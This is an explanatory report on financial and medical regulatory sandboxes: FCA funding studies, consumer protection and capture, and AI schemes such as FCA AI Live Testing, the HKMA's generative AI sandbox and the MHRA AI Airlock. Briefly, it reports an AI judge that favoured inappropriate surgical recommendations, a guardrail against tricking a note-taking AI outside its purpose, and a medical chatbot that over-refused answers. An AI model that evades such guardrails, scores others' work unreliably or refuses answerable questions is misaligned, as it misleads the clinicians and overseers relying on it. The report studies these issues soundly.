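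The stablecoin evidence will also be limited, because it comes from only four firms and their proposed uses, which range from everyday payments to crypto trading and settlement between institutions, are only partly comparable. The timetable was tight too. The FCA expected testing to begin in the first quarter of 2026, so a test of the usual six months would end between July and September, about when crypto firms could start applying for licences under the new regime.

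The FCA found that in 2025 sandboxes and pilots around the world shifted from broad support for innovation towards specific themes such as digital assets, AI and electronic identity checks. But a regulator can hold a themed round only on a subject it has already recognised, and a sandbox that takes any product at any time is one way to find such subjects. For example, the FCA had accepted a firm with a sterling stablecoin into its ordinary sandbox before it opened its stablecoin round, according to The Full FX's *FCA Launches Sterling Stablecoin Sandbox*.

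## What is the evidence that sandboxes work?

Supporters claim that sandboxes help the firms inside them, teach the regulator something useful, and protect customers. A scheme could do one of these and fail at the others. Economists have tested the claim about firms with data on company funding, and they disagree about the result. The evidence on what regulators learn comes mostly from their own accounts, and almost nobody has measured what happens to customers.

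More than 95 other regulators have copied the FCA's sandbox, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. Allen, a law professor and long-standing critic of sandboxes, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that the independent research can't show whether anyone except the participating firms is better off, because it has mostly measured whether those firms raise money and obtain patents.

### Do firms raise more money?

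The best-known study is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and one at a French university. They used funding records from 2014 to mid-2019 in PitchBook, a commercial database, where they found 106 of the 118 entrants in the FCA's first five cohorts. After excluding members of large groups such as Lloyds and firms with missing details, they had 56 firms and 908 observations, each covering one firm in one quarter.

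They could not simply compare these firms with the rest of the industry, because the FCA picks firms that it thinks promising. Instead they compared firms that entered early with firms that entered later. Suppose one firm entered in November 2016 and another in July 2018. The economists measured how the first firm's fundraising changed after November 2016, and subtracted the change in the second firm's fundraising over the same months, when it was still outside. Since the FCA eventually accepted both, a lasting difference in quality between accepted and rejected firms can't explain the result. Roughly, the equation they estimated was:

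*log(1 + capital raised) = firm's usual level + level for all firms in that quarter + β × (1 after entry, 0 before) + other terms*

They estimated β at 0.148, which they read as a 15% increase in capital raised, or about $700,000 for an average deal. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The often-repeated claim that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise capital comes from this comparison. If each quarter were independent and the higher rate lasted for two years, the chance of raising any money in that time would rise from about 40% to about 54%.

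The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. The economists found no statistically significant effect when they left out the first four quarters. They concluded that investors reacted to the FCA's acceptance of a firm rather than just discovering its quality over time. The effect was larger for young firms, about which investors know little, and firms attracted more new investors after entry. It was smaller where the chief executive had a background in law or finance, which suggests that the FCA's advice also mattered. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, later added that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents than comparable firms.

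### What the comparison can and cannot rule out

The design accounts well for some rival explanations. A boom in financial technology would have helped early and late entrants alike, so it would not explain a difference between them. The economists also found no sign that firms were already raising more money in the four quarters before they entered the sandbox.

The study deals less well with firms choosing when to apply. The FCA admits only firms that are ready to test, and a firm that has just finished a working product is likely to attract investors then anyway. Such a firm would raise more money soon after entry even if the sandbox did nothing for it. The sandbox may also have brought forward money that the firm would have raised a year later. The effect fades, which fits that explanation about as well as it fits the economists' own.

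The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Cornelli and colleagues compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered, their preferred matching method again gave about 15%, but other methods gave only 3% to 6%. The percentage is also hard to interpret. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the economists added one to every amount, which makes the result depend on the unit of money. Their summary statistics list a maximum of $387 million with a log value of 1.583, which implies units of $100 million. In those units, the estimate of 0.148 means a rise of about 15% in *the amount raised plus $100 million*, not in the amount raised alone. The 3.1-point rise in the chance of raising capital doesn't depend on the unit, so it is the better number to remember.

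The UK's Financial Conduct Authority knows which applicants it only narrowly rejected from its sandbox. Comparing them with the firms it admitted would be a more convincing test of whether the sandbox works, since both groups wanted to enter and thought they were ready.

### Stronger firms, but no visible boost

Oxford researchers Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year that had not entered the sandbox. This let them examine separately whether sandbox firms were stronger than their peers and whether they improved after entry.

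Sandbox firms were larger than their peers, with about 22 employees on average compared with 11, and they raised capital more often, in 17% of quarters compared with 13%. But the researchers found no significant improvement in size or fundraising after firms entered the sandbox. In the raw figures, sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% afterwards. The researchers also compared early with late entrants among sandbox firms alone, much as the BIS economists had done, and again found no significant gain.

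This supports the objection that sandboxes select firms that would have succeeded anyway, but doesn't prove it, because the fundraising sample had only 38 sandbox firms and 38 peers. The main test estimated a fall of 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of nearly 6. The BIS economists' estimate of 3.1 points is well inside that range, so the two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest.

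Hellmann and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the "other terms" in the BIS equation, which let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. With these terms included, β is the effect of entry on a firm for which all of these variables are zero. Unless the economists rescaled them, that is a brand-new company outside London whose chief executive is a woman. Few firms in the sample fit that description, since 80% had male chief executives and the median firm was four years old.

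The Oxford researchers did find a benefit for other firms. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of its competitors raised money after a year. This may be because competitors can copy a solution that a regulator has already accepted, such as an online quiz through which investors confirm that they understand the risks. However, the researchers tested nine time lags for each outcome, so a result or two may look significant by chance. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow. I would still take the finding seriously because it bears on competition, the FCA's official reason for having a sandbox.

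### What the FCA reports about its firms

In its own assessment, published in October 2017, the FCA reported that 75% of the firms in its first sandbox cohort had completed their tests, and that around 90% of those were preparing for a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished had received investment during or after the test, and about a third had substantially changed their business model because of what they learned. The FCA accepted 50 firms across the first two cohorts, but nine were unable to test, some because they could not secure a partner they needed.

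These figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. The first cohort had at most 24 firms, so the 40% of finishers that found investors are probably fewer than ten companies, and some of those would have found investors without the FCA. The most useful figure may be the third of firms that changed course, since finding a flaw in a test with a few hundred customers can prevent it from affecting a million. But start-ups often change their plans, and nobody knows how many of these firms would have done so without the sandbox.

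A survey described in Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) found firms broadly supportive of the sandbox, although some had trouble finding customers to test on and wanted more clarity about how the test would end. By April 2021, 22% of firms that had been through the sandbox were out of business, according to a count by the news site AltFi that Chatenay (2021) reports in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*. That failure rate is not obviously bad for start-ups, and it is compatible with the BIS economists' finding that sandbox firms survived more often than similar ones.

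Promotional material tends to omit these qualifications. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, for example, presents the 50% and 15% as an "immediate and measurable" effect of the sandbox. The data behind both numbers end in 2019, and conditions have changed since. In 2025 investors concentrated their money on fewer, more mature firms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA innovation insights report for 2025* (2026), which summarizes the FCA's Innovation Insights report. The sandbox's effect on young firms could therefore be larger or smaller today.

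### What regulators learn

A rule change that results from a test is the clearest sign that the regulator learned from it, but good examples are hard to find. In its 2017 report, the FCA judged the sandbox against four expected benefits (faster launches, easier access to finance, more products, and better safeguards in those products), which did not include better rules.

The FCA did learn something about how products behave. One firm in the sandbox sent money from Britain to South Africa by changing pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm calculated that its best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Tests of this kind also showed the FCA that the value of a digital currency could swing during a transfer, that fees and delays were hard to predict, and that there were not always enough exchanges on which to convert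 the money.

Some of this seems to have influenced policy. In a later review, quoted in G2's *How governments drive financial services innovation with fintech sandboxes*, the FCA wrote that its work with firms using distributed ledgers, such as blockchains, "subsequently informed" its position on which cryptoassets it regulates. This is weaker evidence than a rule changed because of a test result, and the FCA might have learned much of what informed its position by talking to the firms.

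The FCA's more recent accounts mostly describe activity. In its April 2026 Innovation Insights report, the FCA says it wants to use what it learns from firms to support "evidence-led policy". The page *Innovation insights 2025* lists the FCA's work that year as new services for firms, the stablecoin round, more international cooperation and attendance at over 70 industry events. Of these, the stablecoin round comes closest to testing a rule. For AI, the FCA expects to publish examples of good and poor practice and has promised "no new rules", according to CMS's *FCA* (2026).

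A regulator can learn something valuable from a sandbox without changing a rule. If a test shows that an existing rule suits a new product, the regulator is right to keep it, and the firm now knows how the rule applies. But a regulator that learned nothing would also keep its rules, so outsiders can't tell which happened unless the regulator publishes what it expected and what it found.

Allen doubts that sandboxes are a good way for regulators to learn, because firms volunteer for them. A regulator doesn't see the firms that designed their products to comply with the law from the start, or the firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. This matters a great deal if the regulator wants to know how common a problem is, but less if the problem lies in the rule, since a single firm can show that a requirement is impossible to meet.

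Allen also cites a 2019 report by a United Nations advocate for financial inclusion and a research centre at Cambridge, which concluded that regulators did not need live testing to settle most of the questions that sandbox tests raised. An "innovation office", where staff answer firms' questions, often achieved similar results for less money. Most of the questions in these early sandboxes were apparently about what the law required, and testing on customers is an expensive way to answer those. Live testing is more useful for questions about behaviour, such as whether people understand a warning.

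### What happens to customers

The evidence on consumer protection is mostly a list of precautions. The FCA reported that every test followed the FCA's standard safeguards, including a plan for closing the test at any point with little harm to customers. One firm used its plan because too few customers signed up. Many of the firms that sent money through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost.

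These are sensible measures, but they don't show how customers fared. To show that, a regulator would have to publish how many people took part, how many complained or lost money, and how much compensation they received, and compare those figures with the same figures for similar products outside the sandbox. I have not found a study that does this. Cornelli and colleagues say they did not measure effects on consumers or financial stability, which they expected to take years to appear and to be hard to measure.

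The lack of any well-known disaster in the FCA's sandbox is mildly reassuring, because the press would probably have noticed if a test had ruined thousands of people. But the tests are small by design, so most failures would be small too, and the press seldom reports problems that affect only a few dozen customers.

Canada's experience is less reassuring. Allen describes research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, on how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee crypto trading platforms. The regulators kept platforms on special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional markets, or if customers had already suffered enough harm to draw public attention. Public Citizen, a US campaign group that opposes such schemes, adds that some Canadian firms could not comply with the ordinary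 rules when their terms expired. The regulator then had to choose between closing a business that had customers and extending the exemption.

This evidence comes from one country and one unusually difficult industry, so it doesn't establish that sandboxes generally fail customers, but it shows that the way a test ends matters. India requires customers to leave the service when the test ends, which is inconvenient for the firm but leaves the regulator free to reject the service.

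### An official badge

Investors and customers may take a firm's admission to a sandbox as a sign that its product is safe, when the regulator has judged only that it is worth testing. The FCA insists that it doesn't pick winners, but Hellmann and colleagues note that firms told Deloitte acceptance made them more credible to both groups. The BIS economists' explanation of the funding effect also depends partly on investors treating acceptance as a mark of quality. Evidence that sandboxes help firms in this way therefore strengthens the concern that admission is mistaken for an endorsement.

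If the FCA selects stronger firms for its sandbox, as the Oxford study suggests, investors are right to consider admission when judging whether a company will grow. But admission is of little help to customers who want to know whether a product will harm them, because a firm with plenty of staff and funding can still sell a bad product.

### Privilege and capture

If sandbox firms gain an advantage, their competitors may be harmed. Knight and Mitchell (2020), in *The Sandbox Paradox*, call this the risk of "regulatory privilege" and suggest ways to limit it. The available evidence doesn't show much harm to competitors. The Oxford researchers found that competitors raised money more often, though they would be expected to raise less if sandbox firms were taking money from them.

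Capture is harder to assess. A regulator is captured when it puts the interests of the firms it supervises ahead of the public's, which can happen without any corruption. Allen argues that sandboxes make capture more likely because the regulator chooses a firm, works closely with it for months, and then wants it to succeed. Staff who learn about a technology mostly from the firm that sells it may come to see its risks as the firm does. The risk of capture is greater when the technology is complicated and the regulator has few experts of its own.

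I think the objection that sandboxes lead to regulatory capture is plausible but unproven. Sandbox supporters can reply that regulators talk to firms with or without a sandbox, and that a written plan with success criteria is better protection than an informal meeting. The FCA also rejects most applicants, which suggests that it doesn't simply do what the industry wants. But capture would show up in how the FCA treats firms after admitting them, and no one has compared, for instance, how often it takes action against former sandbox firms and against similar firms that never took part.

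### Competition between countries

Countries also use sandboxes to attract technology firms, and critics worry that regulators will compete by offering weaker rules. Regulators do have an incentive to compete; the FCA, for example, lists stronger support for UK competitiveness among its aims for 2026. But the rapid spread of sandboxes doesn't show that standards fell, since a country can adopt a sandbox without weakening its rules.

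Cooperation between regulators could reduce the temptation, but the main attempt at joint testing achieved little. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test a product in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the criteria of every country where it wanted to test. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round. Allen suspects that regulators who want their own firms to succeed will also be reluctant to share what they learn about those firms.

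### Cost

Sandboxes are expensive because each firm needs individual attention. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 United Nations and Cambridge report said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. In Britain, regulated firms pay for the FCA's sandbox through levies, so established companies help fund their future competitors.

Whether sandboxes are good value depends on the cost per firm, which neither the BIS economists nor the Oxford researchers estimated. Even with an estimate, comparing that cost with the money sandbox firms raise would be misleading, because investment is not the same as public benefit and some of the money would otherwise have gone to other firms.

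Defenders of sandboxes usually argue that staff time is what makes them useful, so a cheap one would achieve little. The BIS finding that chief executives with a legal or financial background gained less is consistent with this, since they presumably needed less help from a case officer. But it also supports critics who say that a regulator could give the same advice without running a live test or relaxing any rules. A regulator could test this by offering some eligible firms only advice and others the full sandbox, then comparing how the firms and their customers fared.

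## How do financial and health regulators test AI products in sandboxes?

The FCA has set up two schemes for firms that need different levels of help with their AI products. The Supercharged Sandbox gives early projects data, computing power and AI tools. AI Live Testing puts nearly finished products on the market, where the FCA can monitor their effects on real customers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the city's central bank, runs a sandbox for banks that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. Because a wrong answer from medical AI can injure a patient, the MHRA designed its hospital tests not to affect anyone's care.

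### Data and computing for early projects

The Supercharged Sandbox resembles the virtual sandbox that the FCA left to industry in 2015. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, firms work in a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, software for building AI, and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Specialists in finance, AI and regulation advise the firms. The technology companies NayaOne and NVIDIA support the scheme, and Anthropic gives the second cohort access to its AI model Claude.

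Despite its name, the Supercharged Sandbox is closer to an isolated test environment than to a regulatory sandbox, because firms develop their products there without customers. A firm can therefore find out that its fraud detector misses half the fraudulent payments before anyone relies on it. But synthetic data contain only the kinds of fraud that their makers thought of, so a good result is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new kind of fraud.

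The first cohort ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants (17%). For the second, which runs from July to December 2026, it chose 21 of 199 (11%). As in the FCA's always-open sandbox, demand rose much faster than the number of places. The second cohort includes the pension company Scottish Widows, the payments firm TrueLayer and the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity. Some participants are working on payments by AI agents (programs that act on a customer's behalf), and others on fraud detection or services for vulnerable customers. The FCA states that taking part does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product.

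### AI Live Testing on real customers

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires firms joining the scheme to have a working product, have done some testing, and plan to launch within a few months. If the product needs a licence, the FCA expects the firm to hold one. The scheme is for firms that keep running pilots and never launch. Towers (2026), head of the FCA's data science unit, calls this problem "POC paralysis" (short for proof of concept) in *AI Live Testing*.

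The work has three phases. In discovery, the firm and the FCA discuss what the AI system is for, how it works, who is accountable for it, and what could go wrong for customers or markets. In framework validation, they examine whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. In system testing and evaluation, the firm runs the product in the market and monitors it against the risks and measures it agreed with the FCA. The two then assess the findings together.

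For example, a bank might want to test a chatbot for customers in debt. In discovery, the bank and the FCA might identify the risk that the chatbot recommends a loan the customer can't afford. The bank might then propose that human advisers check 200 random conversations a week, and that it switch the chatbot off if more than a set number contain such advice. In framework validation, the FCA would ask whether 200 conversations are enough to detect the problem and whether the advisers would recognise it. During the live test, the bank would do the checking and the FCA could ask to see the results.

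The FCA sets no standard score for accuracy or fairness. Each firm has its own measures, some numerical and some not, because a chatbot and a money-laundering detector fail in different ways. This makes it hard for the FCA to compare firms' results, which it had hoped to do for its stablecoin cohort.

Firms measure their own products, with technical help from Advai, a British AI-testing company. Advai's staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements and see everything that firms send to the FCA. They bring expertise that few regulators have in-house. But Advai both supports firms during the tests and helps the FCA evaluate those tests, so it may be reluctant to conclude later that a test it accepted was too weak.

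The FCA's AI Live Testing is not an audit or a technical certification, and it does not establish that a product complies with other regulatory frameworks. If a rule causes difficulty, the FCA may consider individual guidance or a waiver. It can end a firm's participation at any time, and may do so if the firm materially changes how it uses the AI. The FCA and the firm agree on safeguards case by case, so there is no standard cap on customers or losses.

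### Which firms took part

The first cohort of the FCA's AI Live Testing started in October 2025 with seven firms: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. They worked on retail services such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. Eight firms began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows, which was also in the first cohort. Their projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents, and detection of money laundering (FCA, 2026).

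That makes 14 firms, including several of Britain's largest banks. AI Live Testing has therefore reached the established companies that the always-open sandbox had trouble attracting. A large bank already has a licence and customers, but it is unsure how the regulator will judge its AI.

Most AI in British finance reaches customers without going through the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme. In an FCA and Bank of England survey published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 firms that responded said they used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, so a firm that expects awkward questions can launch without it, as long as it follows the ordinary rules. The FCA can learn from firms that volunteer, but it can't use the scheme to stop a careless one.

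### What the FCA has published so far

Early in 2026, Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative*. The FCA then agreed to publish examples of good and poor practice, as the committee had recommended. It published them with 20 short case studies on 19 October 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

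One firm kept an up-to-date list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, and its chatbot used the list to alert human advisers, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so nobody knew where to take problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also warned firms against relying on language models to spot vulnerable customers without proper tests and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

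The FCA based this useful advice on its ordinary supervision, an online survey and conversations with industry, as well as the live tests. The examples don't create new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

A separate evaluation of AI Live Testing should be more revealing. The FCA first planned to publish it near the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). The evaluation will assess whether the scheme met its aims and may help the FCA decide whether to make the scheme permanent. It would be most useful to outsiders if it reported how often the products failed with real customers and how many of those failures the firms had anticipated.

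### Hong Kong's sandbox for generative AI

The HKMA has already published technical findings from its first cohort, which ran from early 2025 to October that year. The HKMA and Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre, give banks shared computing power, supervisory feedback and technical guidance. The HKMA chose 15 projects, by ten banks and four technology partners, from over 40 proposals, according to its *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). It preferred new and technically complex ideas that other banks could copy, and considered whether applicants would use the shared computers fairly.

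Banks tried generative AI for jobs such as checking customers' identities, assessing credit risk, and detecting deepfakes (fake videos or recordings of real people). Preparing the data often took at least as much time and money as adapting the model. To protect privacy, some banks replaced account numbers with random codes before giving the data to the model, and kept the key elsewhere. Most used about 70–80% of their examples for training and another 10–20% to choose the best version of the model. They held back about 10% for a final test, so that the model could not score well by memorising the answers.

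The held-back examples test how a model handles new cases similar to those it was trained on. Because they come from the same collection as the training data, they won't show how the model performs when customers ask different questions or criminals change their methods. The HKMA calls this final test a proxy for real-world performance, which is fair only while real cases resemble the data.

The most prominent results are time savings. According to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports by 30% to 80%, and cut some document processing from a day to about five minutes. Faster reporting is an improvement only if the reports still include the important transactions. To check this, a bank would need to count what the old and new processes each missed.

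For the second cohort, the HKMA (2025) chose 27 projects from 20 banks and 14 technology partners, out of more than 60 proposals. The focus is now less on what AI can do and more on whether banks can use it securely and reliably. The HKMA is particularly interested in "A.I. vs A.I.", the use of AI to control the risks of other AI. For example, a second model might check a chatbot's answers, since people can't read them all. British radiologists have had a chance to evaluate this kind of checker.

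### The AI Airlock

In the UK, an AI product with a medical purpose is legally a medical device. The MHRA, which regulates such devices, wrote many of its requirements for products that don't change after manufacture. It launched the AI Airlock sandbox to find out where those requirements don't suit AI. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

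The Airlock has three settings. A "simulation" is a workshop in which doctors, engineers, regulators and lawyers discuss a product and its problems. In virtual testing, a company runs its AI on real or synthetic data, away from patients. In real-world testing, hospital staff use the AI in its normal surroundings but don't base decisions about patients on its output. The MHRA accepts less realistic tests to avoid irreversible harm, whereas the FCA lets customers act on an AI's output because a bank can usually reimburse their losses.

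Firms had only two weeks to apply for the pilot. About 40 did; three quarters had 50 employees or fewer, and only two were large companies. The MHRA suspects that bigger organisations could not get internal approval in time, which is a reason to accept applications all year. It chose five firms, one of which became insolvent and withdrew.

Philips tested AutoImpression, which summarises a radiologist's findings, to learn whether a company can use AI-written radiology reports as test data and whether one language model can judge another's work. It generated 4,000 synthetic reports, and two radiologists reviewed the AI judge's scores for a sample of 70 reports with summaries. They agreed with the scores in 84% of cases for clarity, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery,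 which a radiologist would not normally suggest. An AI checker can therefore favour the mistakes it is meant to catch, so a bank that adopts "A.I. vs A.I." would be wise to compare its checker's judgements with people's first.

OncoFlow's product collects information about cancer patients and suggests treatments from clinical guidelines. The MHRA and the company explored how such a product should explain its output to doctors. When a report lacked a detail such as the tumour's grade, the product wrote "Not Reported" instead of guessing. This left summaries less complete but avoided a false impression of certainty.

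Newton's Tree brought FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals, to the sandbox. It tracked X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow, including how often staff agreed with the AI. In Glasgow, agreement rose over time, which may mean that staff had stopped checking the AI's results. A test of the software alone would not have shown this rise. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and some worked at night, while the Leeds readers were mostly experienced and worked office hours. These early results can't separate the effects of fatigue and inexperience, and one person could have produced much of the trend.

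### Can a medical chatbot stop inventing answers?

The fourth product in the pilot, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions about treatment. Language models sometimes produce convincing but false statements (hallucinations), and they may answer the same question differently each time. UK law requires a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks, but existing guidance doesn't explain how to assess these two risks. The MHRA wanted to know whether a company could control them through product design.

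AutoMedica's design uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor asks a question, the system first finds relevant passages in the national clinical guidelines and the standard British reference on medicines. The language model then writes its answer from those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training.

To test this, AutoMedica gave doctors questions based on the same sources. Each doctor used either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without being told which. Reviewers checked every answer by hand for hallucinations and omissions, where the system failed to answer. AutoMedica first tested an early version, then an improved one that could draw on more information about medicines.

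| System | Answers checked | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, first comparison | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, improved version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, second comparison | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided false answers partly by refusing to answer. Its strict safety rules made it have trouble with unfamiliar wording, and it lacked information about medicines. The improved version refused much less often, but its answers still depended on how a question was worded. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

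AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each. The repeated answers scored 94% and 97% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, so most of the variation was in phrasing. Answers can still score highly on such measures when they differ in a small but important detail, such as 50 milligrams instead of 5.

The company then scored the risk with a common method for medical devices:

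*risk = likelihood of the error × severity of the error*

ChatGPT-4o scored 9 (3 × 3), which counts as high, and SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1), which counts as low. AutoMedica gave omissions the lowest severity because a doctor can't act on a missing answer. That seems slightly generous, since a busy doctor may then rely on memory, but the doctor at least knows the answer is missing, which is safer than being misled.

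The difference between the two systems is convincing, but the zero needs more care. When a test finds no errors, a rough upper limit for the true error rate is:

*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers checked*

With 436 answers, that is about 0.7%, or one answer in 145. At that rate, a service answering 10,000 questions a day would give about 70 false answers daily. AutoMedica had calculated that it needed 203 answers from each system to distinguish a 5% rate from zero. The test was large enough to show that SmartGuideline beats an ordinary chatbot, but it would have to be far larger to show that hallucinations almost never happen.

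The test also left out two checks that would matter to a hospital. All the questions came from sources that SmartGuideline could search, so the test didn't measure how it responds to a question the guidelines don't cover. AutoMedica also had no time to compare it with a doctor who simply looks up the guideline.

### What the MHRA changed afterwards

The MHRA made recommendations that follow fairly directly from what happened to SmartGuideline. It recommended that its future guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation and tell companies to repeat their safety tests after any change to a model, in case a fix for hallucinations causes more omissions. It also called for clearer instructions on how doctors and patients should report hallucinations, because rare ones may not show up before launch.

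The MHRA made 40 recommendations from the pilot, which are not rules yet, and passed its findings to a national commission on AI in healthcare. In September 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, including approval in stages, continuous monitoring after launch, and stronger enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The commission also consulted patients, doctors and industry, so it is hard to trace the influence of any one test. The Airlock's second evaluation found that participants were satisfied, and that their most common request was for clearer guidance.

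Work on synthetic data is more advanced. The MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy group, have published *PHG Foundation's Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, a report for companies that want to use synthetic data as evidence. The MHRA considers that the report addresses one of the pilot's recommendations, although the work behind it ran alongside the Airlock independently.

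A product that completes the Airlock has no special legal status. MHRA staff did not see the datasets that companies used in the pilot or review their technical files, because they were looking for gaps in the regulations rather than judging the products. In the second phase, the companies also did all the testing and analysis, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. That is acceptable for finding unclear rules, but a hospital deciding whether to buy SmartGuideline would want someone independent to repeat the test.

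### Safeguards that worked only in the laboratory

For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. It organised them around three subjects, described in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026): the limits of a product's intended purpose, the accuracy of AI that analyses patient samples, and changes to products after launch.

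| Product | What it does | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients | When does note-taking become advice on diagnosis? |
| Nu & Aegis | Talks to and monitors people who are losing weight | When does a wellness service become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital | How can a shared NHS data platform help monitor it? |
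| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How can a firm monitor accuracy when patients are few? |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions that may be cancer | How can a firm detect worse results on some skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit it when laboratories differ? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a firm evaluate it, and manage retraining? |

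Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went beyond workshops, which can reveal unclear rules but can't measure how often a product fails.

The maker of TORTUS tested two safeguards, first in a virtual setting and then on data from real use. The Shell, which removes invented statements from the notes, worked in both. The Context Guardrail is meant to stop people from tricking the AI into doing something outside its purpose. It worked well against deliberate tricks in the virtual test but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick the AI.

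Even when no one tried to trick the product, about 39% of real notes contained something outside its intended purpose with no safeguards active. With safeguards on, the share fell to 20%. Most of that improvement probably came from controls other than the Context Guardrail, which had little effect in real use. A disclaimer would not have prevented the remaining cases. They matter legally as well as medically, because a note-taker that suggests diagnoses may need to meet stricter requirements.

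Numan, which makes Nu & Aegis, found that a product can cross that line gradually. Remembering a customer's history, tailoring advice to a condition and including blood results that a clinician has reviewed may each seem harmless, but workshop participants thought the combination made the service look like a medical device. A company that assesses each new feature separately could miss this, so the MHRA favours periodic reviews of the whole product.

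### The Airlock's expansion in 2026

The government has funded a third phase of the Airlock for three years from April 2026. This phase will focus on monitoring products after launch and managing changes to them. The MHRA was taking applications by the autumn. The MHRA and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust have also started a sandbox that tests health technologies in ordinary NHS settings. One early project may be a tool that identifies patients at higher risk of complications from long-term conditions. The separate Airlock for mental health technologies followed in November.

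Three years of funding should help with a problem in the pilot, whose participants had only a few months to design, run and write up their tests. Several thought this too short to settle the questions they had raised. Slow changes, such as doctors gradually checking the AI's output less, are especially hard to study in that time. But the third phase still focuses on a chosen subject, and the FCA's two AI schemes and the HKMA's sandbox admit firms in cohorts, so none of these dedicated AI schemes is both always open and open to any subject.

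### The model underneath

These schemes test products with a defined use, such as answering questions about guidelines or detecting fraud. These products often depend on a model that another company built. People frequently ask the FCA whether AI Live Testing covers foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. Towers replies that the scheme tests AI systems, because the risks of AI can only be understood in the setting where a firm uses it.

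SmartGuideline offers some evidence for that view. AutoMedica reduced false answers by controlling the model's sources, and a test of the model alone would not have measured that effect. A bank can also test its debt chatbot on questions about debt, whereas testing each model for every job it might do would never end.

However, a firm that rents a model doesn't control it. If the supplier updates the model, a product that has already passed its test may start to behave differently. Companies in the Airlock told the MHRA that such changes are hard to tie to a particular event, so it is difficult to know when to test again. The FCA expects firms to understand how far they depend on a single model. But if ten banks build chatbots on the same model and an update introduces a fault, all ten could mislead their customers on the same day. A test of one bank's chatbot would measure only the harm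 to that bank's customers.

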